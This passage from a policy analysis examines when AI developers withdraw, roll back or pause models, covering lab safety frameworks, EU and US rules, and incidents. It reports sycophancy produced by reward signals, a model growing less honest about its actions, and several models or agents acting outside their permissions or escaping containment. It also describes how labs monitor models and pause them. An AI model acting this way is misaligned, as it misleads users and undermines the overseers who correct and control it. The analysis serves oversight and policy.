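| A live model's safeguards fall short | Interim measures, then withdrawal with a replacement | No set action; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| The company needs evidence that a live model is safe enough | It specifies the evidence in advance and reviews it regularly | It presents its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Nobody can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold | The company treats the model as having crossed | The company discusses in the Risk Report whether it believes the model has crossed |
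| An emergency requires restricted access | Written procedures and exercises | No equivalent |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The company must keep to the safeguards it describes there or report the change, usually in a later Risk Report. This commitment therefore requires the company to disclose a lapse in the safeguards, but not to withdraw the model.

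Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests part of its argument about misaligned models on eight claims, including "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". This resembles a driverless-car company's safety case under UL 4600, except that version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not require a measurement and a threshold for each claim. Adding them would restore much of what Anthropic dropped from version 2.2.

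Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. A promise to delay fits a planned release better than a model people already use. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

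Anthropic can do more than it has promised. It says in the same policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### Why the company dropped the promise

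According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the 2026 policy, the company argues that such a pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive objecting to making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

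This is a serious argument about training. A company that stops training for a year may fall behind for good, and the pause may not make its rivals' models any safer.

The argument is much weaker as a reason to drop the promise to withdraw a live model. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have kept serving customers with another model and could have continued its research. It would have lost some revenue and some customers, perhaps many if the replacement was much worse. The argument is weaker still as a reason not to specify evidence beforehand, since a rival gains nothing when Anthropic writes down what would show that its model is safe.

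### Other laboratories and their launch plans

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the published policies of twelve companies. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of them have conditions for halting deployment plans and eight have conditions for halting development. Combining the two lists gives this breakdown:

| Halting conditions | Companies |
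|---|---|
| For deployment plans and for development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| For deployment plans only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| For development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| For neither | Cohere |

METR's count of nine covers companies that have committed to stop deploying if a dangerous capability appears before they have suitable safeguards. A company can satisfy most of these commitments by postponing a launch, so the nine have not necessarily promised to pull a live model. The comparison dates from December 2025 and includes Anthropic's version 2.2 and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. Both companies have since published new documents; Meta's is the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

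In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, which METR quotes, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that could help a novice create a known biological threat would have High capability. For models at the "Critical" level, which could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also required safeguards during development.

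Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used "Critical Capability Levels". A model reaches such a level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources cause severe additional harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the company's critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk.

These thresholds could apply after a launch, for example if someone attached new tools to a deployed model and found that it had become "High". OpenAI's phrase "We do not deploy" could then mean that OpenAI must stop serving the model, or only that it may not launch another one like it. A company under commercial pressure would have good reason to prefer the second reading, so a clear policy would cover this case explicitly.

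### The European code, step by step

The European Commission's code of practice covers deployed models more directly. Its safety chapter applies to "systemic" risks from the most advanced models, including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Together, four of its measures work much like a rule for withdrawing a model.

Take an invented provider that tests hacking ability with 200 simulated break-ins. Before launch, its model succeeds in 30% of them.

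| Measure | What the provider has to do | What the invented provider does |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Define measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached, and apply a safety margin | It sets a tier at 50% and a margin of 10 points, so it considers the risk unacceptable from 40% |
| 7.2 | Justify the risk in a report to the EU's AI Office and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail | It names a score of 40%, or a public jailbreak that reliably defeats its safeguards |
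| 3.5 | Monitor the model after release | Outside evaluators connect the model to new agent software, and it succeeds in 43% of the break-ins |
| 4.2 | If the risk is unacceptable, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risk again | It suspends the agent tools for all users until a new assessment finds the risk acceptable |

The margin has to allow for three weaknesses in the original approval. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have understated what it could do, and users may get around the safeguards. The margin also has to cover sampling error. A score of 40% on 200 exercises has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a margin of 2 or 3 points would be too small for sampling error alone.

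Measure 4.2 also applies when a provider can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. If the invented model's score rose from 30% to 34% and then to 38% over two months, the provider would have to act before the score reached 40%. A warning limit at 35% would give the provider time to prepare.

Independent evaluators can catch problems that a provider's own monitoring misses. Under Measure 3.5, the European Commission expects providers to give these evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

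The code still leaves the most important choices to the provider, which picks the tests, the tiers and the margin, and decides which response is "necessary". A provider that set its tier at 90% would have to justify that to the AI Office, but no number in the code rules it out. The AI Office treats what it receives as confidential under the AI Act, so customers will not know a provider's conditions for withdrawal unless the provider publishes them.

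### Duties under the AI Act itself

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those banks use to assess people's credit. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

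Article 79 gives national authorities a similar power. An authority that finds that a risky system does not comply can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can itself restrict or withdraw the system.

Lawmakers originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk duties, including Article 20, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

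Both articles apply only when a system fails to comply, so a system can perform badly without triggering them. But the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions. A provider that declares 95% accuracy has in effect set a written limit. If accuracy fell to 80% in service, the provider would have trouble arguing that the system still complied. A general-purpose chatbot has no declared accuracy figure unless someone adapts it for a high-risk use.

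### California and Washington

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted by METR. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the law gives no official the power to pull a model from service.

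Under SB 53, the state can seek a fine if a developer breaks its published framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will withdraw the model within 24 hours" can break the law by taking longer, so it may prefer to write "we will take appropriate measures," a promise it would almost never break. Anthropic says it handles SB 53's specific thresholds in a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

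In June 2026, the federal government used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service, although Congress had not designed those controls for recalling faulty models. Several proposals would create a more specific power.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, describes a bill that Senate negotiators were drafting to let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. In September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. A power to block releases might not cover models already in use.

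Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would cover models already in service. It would allow a ban on a model's "release or usage", according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A judge in Washington could impose the ban only if the model posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the same figures for blocking a release, and SB 53 uses them to define catastrophic risk.

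The draft sets a number for the size of the harm but not for its probability. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 100,000 deaths has an expected toll of 100, twice the limit, yet a judge might not call that threat "imminent". Such a high threshold protects users from losing a sound model over a disputed jailbreak, but it would also prevent the government from acting against many faulty ones. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor Grok's antisemitic posts would have come close to meeting it, so companies would still need their own limits for such faults.

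In November, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the evaluators as outsiders with access like that of employees, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could help with decisions to withdraw a model, because they could see whether a company had crossed a limit it keeps confidential.

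### Vague promises and rigid ones

Google DeepMind's framework covers misalignment, and Anthropic's current policy includes models that might sabotage the work people rely on them for, though both provisions concern severe or catastrophic harm. Critics' claim that laboratories set thresholds for what a model can do but leave out how it behaves is therefore partly out of date. Critics also say that laboratories never define how much risk is "acceptable".

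Ordinary misbehavior mostly falls outside these policies. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy tracked three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Flattering users or falsely reporting its own actions would not put a model over a threshold in any of them. Of the twelve companies that METR compared, Cohere came closest to covering everyday faults, since it listed insecure code and discriminatory results among its risks, but it was also the only one with no halting conditions.

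Laboratories can fairly reply that they wrote these policies for catastrophes and handle other faults elsewhere. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on social effects. But a usage policy mainly governs what customers may do, so it is unlikely to set limits on the model's own conduct.

The criticism about acceptable risk is better supported. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests.

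The companies' best defense is that precise promises have worked badly. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months and leave a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective computing power, below each threshold. Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of changes that it finished one round of tests three days late. It also admits that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. In 2024 it stopped using tests fixed in advance, saying they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative".

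Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to define. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 then referred to AI that compressed two years of progress into one. This could mean twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, which are very different. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years in one would mean an 81-fold gain, which researchers working twice as fast might not achieve. Anthropic clarified the wording in April and revised the threshold again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

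This record is good evidence that nobody can yet write numerical limits that will last for capabilities models do not have. It is much weaker evidence against limits on a deployed model's behavior, which a company can measure every day. For example, a company can count how often its model misreports its actions, which requires no forecasting. A short grace period would have solved the problem of the late tests, and the public learned of the delay only because Anthropic had written down a deadline.

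A company can also keep a rule fixed while changing the numbers in it. The European code requires each provider to state what would undermine its case for each model, so the conditions can change with every release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy similarly required the company to choose its evidence before relying on it, but allowed different evidence for the next model.

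## What have laboratories done when a model in use misbehaved?

Laboratories' safety policies mostly don't cover ordinary misbehavior, so companies have usually decided how to respond only after it appeared. OpenAI gave the fullest account of such a decision when it explained why it rolled back the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### How a flattering model passed its checks

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Each could combine many small training changes, which staff tested separately and then merged into one model. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, software scores them on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

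The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably pushed the model further toward flattery.

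Changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 points and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.64. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.66. Two changes that each moved 20% of the total weight to user ratings would both look safe when tested separately, but a model trained with both would learn to flatter.

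OpenAI had four main kinds of check before a release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some found it slightly off |
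| A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users | Ratings, preferences and usage in a small group | Users seemed to like it |

The good A/B test result was weaker evidence than it seemed, although the test may have looked like the most realistic check because it used real customers. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just added to the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

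The testers' unease was independent of user ratings, but it was vague. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave the good figures more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

A company can't block every update that somebody finds slightly off, but delaying this one for a week would have done little harm, because users already had a working version. Staff could have treated the testers' doubts as a warning limit and spent the week reading conversations from the trial.

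### Five days from launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. It watched internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

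OpenAI took its first countermeasure about three days after the first users received the update, and finished the rollback after about five. That was quick for a fault that no written limit covered, and having a recent version to return to helped. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people had already used the faulty version.

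OpenAI thanked users who had spoken up, but its accounts do not make clear whether users or its own staff noticed the problem first. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update to users in advance, and its release notes contained little about it.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems. It planned to let volunteers try certain models before release, and promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

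OpenAI applied the new approach to GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but less honest about its actions and less careful about asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). As in April 2025, the company had to weigh an improvement against a fault in behavior, but this time it held the model back. OpenAI's 2025 commitment sets no figure for the bar, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

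### An internal model that outlasted its tests

In 2026 OpenAI also reported misbehavior by models that the public could not use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July, describes a model trained to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI observed it acting outside its permissions during limited internal use.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures, so they gave the company no limit to act on. It paused internal access, and no customers lost service. It has not published the date of the pause, which would show how quickly it reacted.

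The case exposed a weakness in controls that judge one action at a time. A long-running model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to a result that nobody would approve. The imaginary bank's list of permitted tool calls would also fail to detect a harmful combination of permitted calls.

OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The user then examines what happened and may let the model continue. This means a false trigger causes little disruption, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants the task finished. OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It restored limited access after testing the new safeguards. It had deliberately made them strict at first, and has since adjusted them to interrupt less often.

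### The training pause and the 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training but kept its public services running. In July, its models had acted outside their permissions during an internal test, in an incident that affected another AI company, Hugging Face. On 7 August, before the pause, OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

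On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The written threshold explains the slowdown on Astra, but the two-week pause was broader, and OpenAI also linked it to the Hugging Face incident.

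OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. The company still released the model to the public on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, with stronger protections against harmful hacking.

OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping an activity while staff are still unsure what has happened. It works in three steps:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
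2. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing.
3. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

If both periods run in full, the activity can continue for about an hour after the monitoring system first detects it. The rule is a real trigger, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, much like the imaginary bank's 24-hour deadline for explaining a warning.

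The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at or above a certain capability level. OpenAI also required the monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, which in August meant internal use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the covered models.

Under OpenAI's own wording, the pause depends on people starting it and on the mechanism working, although some reports described it as automatic. On 20 September, another OpenAI model acted outside its permissions during training and the mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Companies should test these mechanisms as regularly as nuclear plants test their safety equipment.

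Later that week, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, a few hours after disclosing that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while using federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

Anthropic also paused training. In mid-August, it maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Around the start of September, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents in July led to the pause, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI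 employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). His objection is fair because neither company had told the public beforehand what kind of incident would stop its training, or for how long.

### Grok's posts and Grok's images

xAI's response to Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 was faster than OpenAI's to the GPT-4o update, and more drastic. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code behind the bot brought back some outdated instructions. One of them encouraged Grok to offend people who are "politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The bot began to echo extremist posts, and some of its replies praised Hitler without any prompting.

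xAI staff saw bad replies the next morning, but so could anyone on X, so it is unclear who noticed first. The company had no published limit for such behavior and disabled the bot 16 hours after the update. Its engineers found the cause by experimenting with the instructions, including removing some to see how the replies changed. According to Engadget, xAI then removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

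The incident soon affected another model. Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The programmer Simon Willison recorded xAI's explanation on 15 July (Willison (2025)). This time the company changed the prompts and kept the model in service.

xAI acted much more slowly when people used Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children. Computer Weekly describes a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Just over half of the images it examined showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

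Outsiders raised the alarm about Grok generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM). After nearly a week of criticism, X's safety team responded on 3 January by blaming users and threatening to suspend their accounts, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). X had rules against illegal content that applied to users, but it announced no limits on what Grok could produce.

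X began to restrict image generation and editing the following week. On 12 January the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation. Two days later X announced that it had blocked all users from using the Grok account to edit images of real people into revealing clothing. It also limited image generation through the account to paying subscribers. But TechSpot (2026) reported that people could easily get around the block.

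The block came more than two weeks after the criticism began, compared with 16 hours in July. One likely reason is that xAI could fix the July fault by removing a recent change, which users would not miss. In January it had to remove something people were using, some of them as paying customers.

### Google removes Gemma from one service

Within hours of a senator's complaint, Google announced that it was removing Gemma, a model whose weights anyone can download, from AI Studio, its website for developers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had found that Gemma had produced a made-up accusation of sexual misconduct against her, with links to news articles that did not exist. She wrote to Google's chief executive on Friday, 31 October 2025, and the announcement came late that day, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* (Whitwam,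 2025).

Google did have a written condition in this case. AI Studio was for developers, and users had to confirm that they were developers before using Gemma there. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* (2025) quotes Google's explanation that other people had been asking the model factual questions, which it had never intended. That use was outside Gemma's operating envelope. But Google relied only on users' own word to keep others out, and no published rule made a breach grounds for removal. Google appears to have removed the model because of the senator's letter.

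The removal changed who could easily reach Gemma but did not change the model. Developers could still use it through Google's programming interface, VentureBeat reported, and people who had downloaded the weights kept their copies. The removal makes sense if the problem was mainly that the public mistook a developer's tool for a source of facts. It does little about the false accusations, since a developer could build the same model into a public product. Three weeks later, the senator complained that Google had still not responded meaningfully.

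### Anthropic repairs the service around its models

Users also noticed the decline in quality caused by Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs of August and September 2025 before the company could identify the bugs. Anthropic had no published limit for such a decline. The bugs affected different models and platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

| Fault | Introduced | First fix | Time |
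|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Foreign characters and obvious errors in answers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| Compiler bug that could drop the likeliest next word | 25 August | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 | 10 to 18 days |

The misrouting affected a small share of requests at first, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so some users had a much worse experience than average.

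The compiler bug appeared after engineers removed a workaround that had been hiding it. They had added the workaround in December 2024 to deal with a related fault. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. A change control plan could have required them to run the new code without the workaround for a trial period before removing it permanently.

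Anthropic fixed the routing, reversed the faulty changes and left the models in service. It couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on Claude Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Fixing the faults was the right kind of remedy, because withdrawing the model when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers would have taken it from everyone to protect a few users. The case for acting sooner was much stronger when that share peaked at 16%. Reversing the traffic change of 29 August would probably have removed most of the harm with few drawbacks, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect that change with the jump in complaints.

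The company faced the same difficulty with Claude Code in spring 2026. Three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April, 47 days after the first change, and reset every subscriber's usage limits.

### A model that stayed in service

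Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly remained available in summer 2026 even though it produced explicit content that Anthropic's usage rules forbid. According to Scott's *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, the model complied with all 10 direct requests. A researcher reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty program and received only automated replies. The model handled about 1.17 million API requests on one day in August.

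Ten requests are enough to rule out a rare accident. If they were a fair sample, the model would comply with such requests at least 74% of the time, with 95% confidence. Scott's article is a brief summary of other people's reporting and includes no explanation from Anthropic. It supports the claim that the model stayed in service after the researcher's report, but does not establish that anyone at Anthropic considered the finding and decided to keep the model running.

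Because so many customers were using the model, withdrawing it over explicit text would have been a severe response. Filtering such requests would have been more proportionate. The weaker part of Anthropic's handling, if the report is right, is that Anthropic made no visible decision about a tester's finding. A rule requiring someone to answer each credible report within a week would have fixed that without committing the company to withdrawal.

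### Who noticed, and what decided the response

The table compares these cases. It leaves out the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which the US government ordered.

| Case | Who noticed first | Written limit beforehand | Time to action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Unclear; testers had doubts before launch | Principle against sycophancy, but no test | 3 days to new prompt, 5 to complete rollback | Rollback |
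| Grok posts, July 2025 | Unclear | None published | 16 hours | Bot disabled, then repaired |
| Claude serving faults, 2025 | Users | None published | 8 to 30 days to first fixes | Faulty changes reversed or repaired |
| Gemma, October 2025 | A senator | For developers only, with no trigger | Hours after the letter | Removed from one service |
| Grok images, January 2026 | Users and researchers | Rules for users | More than two weeks to full block | Image features restricted |
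| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Users | None published | 47 days from first change to last fix | Changes reversed or repaired |
| Claude Opus 4.6, summer 2026 | A researcher | Usage rules, with no trigger | No action reported | Stayed in service |
| OpenAI's long-running model, internal use, 2026 | OpenAI | None that covered the failures | Not published | Internal access paused |
| OpenAI training, August 2026 | OpenAI, in its tests of Astra | Critical threshold | Slowdown announced on 7 August | Some training paused for two weeks |
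| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Unclear | 30-minute rule; its role is unclear | Within a week | Training paused |
| Anthropic training, summer 2026 | Unclear | None cited | Not published | Training paused for several weeks |

Outsiders noticed the problem first in five of the seven cases that involved a public service. In those seven cases, no company cited a numerical limit that had required it to act. A published limit clearly shaped the response only once, when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. That limit was a capability threshold, and the public could not yet use the model.

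These counts come from a selected sample and probably exaggerate how often outsiders notice a fault before the company does. If a company's own monitor catches a fault and engineers reverse the change within an hour, the public may never hear of it. Anthropic writes that it doesn't usually share as much technical detail as it did about the 2025 faults, and that it shared more that time because of their scope and complexity.

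The distortion can be large. Suppose a company finds 90 of every 100 faults itself and outsiders find the other 10. If 2% of the faults the company finds and half of those outsiders find become public, outsiders will have found 74% of the publicly known faults, close to the five in seven seen here. Written limits could also look rarer than they are, because a trigger that works early leaves little to report. The sample also omits faults that nobody has noticed, which could make companies' monitoring look better than it is.

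Carmakers leave a more complete record than AI developers because US law requires them to report every safety defect they find, whether or not journalists ask about it. California requires AI developers to report only critical safety incidents, which would leave out most of the faults in the table. A developer could give a fairer picture by publishing the number of rollbacks and suspensions it makes each year, the share prompted by faults that its own monitoring caught first, and the share triggered by a preset limit.

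## What does a false trigger cost, and where should the limit be set?

Whether companies withdraw models too readily depends on the loss from withdrawing a sound model and the harm from keeping a faulty one in service. Even a complete record of rollbacks and suspensions would show only how often companies withdraw models. Decision theory has a simple rule for weighing the loss against the harm.

### Comparing the two losses

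Let p be the probability that a model is faulty, given everything its operator knows. The rule also needs two losses:

- C_F is the loss from pulling a sound model, including interrupted work and the price of a substitute.
- C_M is the loss avoided by pulling a faulty model. It equals the harm the fault would have done, minus the disruption that the withdrawal causes anyway.

An operator that withdraws the model loses C_F if the model was sound, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_F. An operator that keeps the model running has an expected loss of p × C_M. Withdrawal is the better choice when p × C_M is larger than (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to

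p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

Suppose the imaginary bank suspects that its customer-service agent is discouraging people from reporting fraud. Staff could take over the agent's 40,000 daily conversations at an extra cost of $4 each, so C_F is $160,000 a day. If the fault would cost customers $1.76 million a day, C_M is $1.6 million after subtracting the staffing cost. That is ten times C_F, so the bank should withdraw the agent once p passes 9%. If the fault would cost only $800,000 a day, C_M is four times C_F and the limit rises to 20%.

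A good fallback lowers the limit. If the bank had an earlier version it knew was free of the fault, and running it cost only $16,000 a day in extra staff time, the limit for the $800,000 fault would fall from 20% to 2%, and the bank could act on much weaker evidence.

### How much one alarm proves

After an alarm, the probability p that a model is faulty can be much lower than the share of faulty models the monitor catches. Suppose 1% of the agent's versions are faulty, and the monitor raises an alarm for 90% of faulty versions and 5% of sound ones. Among 10,000 versions, the 100 faulty ones set off 90 alarms and the 9,900 sound ones set off 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, so p after one alarm is about 15%.

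A second check that is as accurate as the first and independent of it would raise an alarm for 81 of the 90 faulty versions and about 25 of the 495 sound ones. That raises p to about 77%.

| Evidence | Probability of a fault | If the limit is 9% | If the limit is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 1% | Keep | Keep |
| One alarm | 15% | Withdraw | Keep |
| One alarm, then a clear second check | 2% | Keep | Keep |
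| Two alarms | 77% | Withdraw | Withdraw |

A faulty agent can keep doing harm while the bank waits for the second check. With the larger fault, an hour's wait costs about $11,000 in expected harm, more than the roughly $6,700 for an hour of staff cover. The bank should therefore take the agent out of service while it checks, and put it back if it finds no fault. With the smaller fault, the hour costs about $5,100 in expected harm, less than staff cover, so the agent can stay in service. OpenAI's 30-minute rule similarly limits how long suspicious activity can continue while staff investigate.

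Some monitors produce stronger evidence than this one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation immediately after answering. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. If a monitor for faulty versions had the same 78% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, one alarm would raise p from 1% to 44%.

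Self-assessment looks for harmful conversations, which don't prove that a model is faulty. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about 93% of its flags will be mistaken. Each assessment includes a priority score for human review, which is sensible when most flags are wrong.

### Cheaper steps than withdrawal

Instead of withdrawing the agent completely, the bank could send questions about fraud to staff and let the agent answer everything else. Suppose this restriction would prevent 80% of the harm and cost $16,000 a day, a tenth as much as full withdrawal.

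After one alarm, the expected daily losses from the larger fault are $271,000 if the bank does nothing, $160,000 if it withdraws the agent and $70,000 if it restricts it. So although withdrawal is better than inaction, the restriction is better than both. The same calculation gives two limits for each fault:

| Harm from the fault | Restrict when p passes | Withdraw when p passes |
|---|---|---|
| $1.76 million a day | 1.1% | 41% |
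| $800,000 a day | 2.5% | 90% |

With either fault, the bank should restrict the agent after one alarm. After two alarms, it should withdraw the agent if the fault is the larger one and otherwise keep the restriction. Costs can therefore justify a warning limit well below the withdrawal limit, provided the warning leads to a protective step as well as an investigation.

The restriction has to fit the fault, though. If the agent were giving bad answers on many subjects and the restriction prevented only 20% of the harm, the bank would do better to withdraw the agent after one alarm about that fault.

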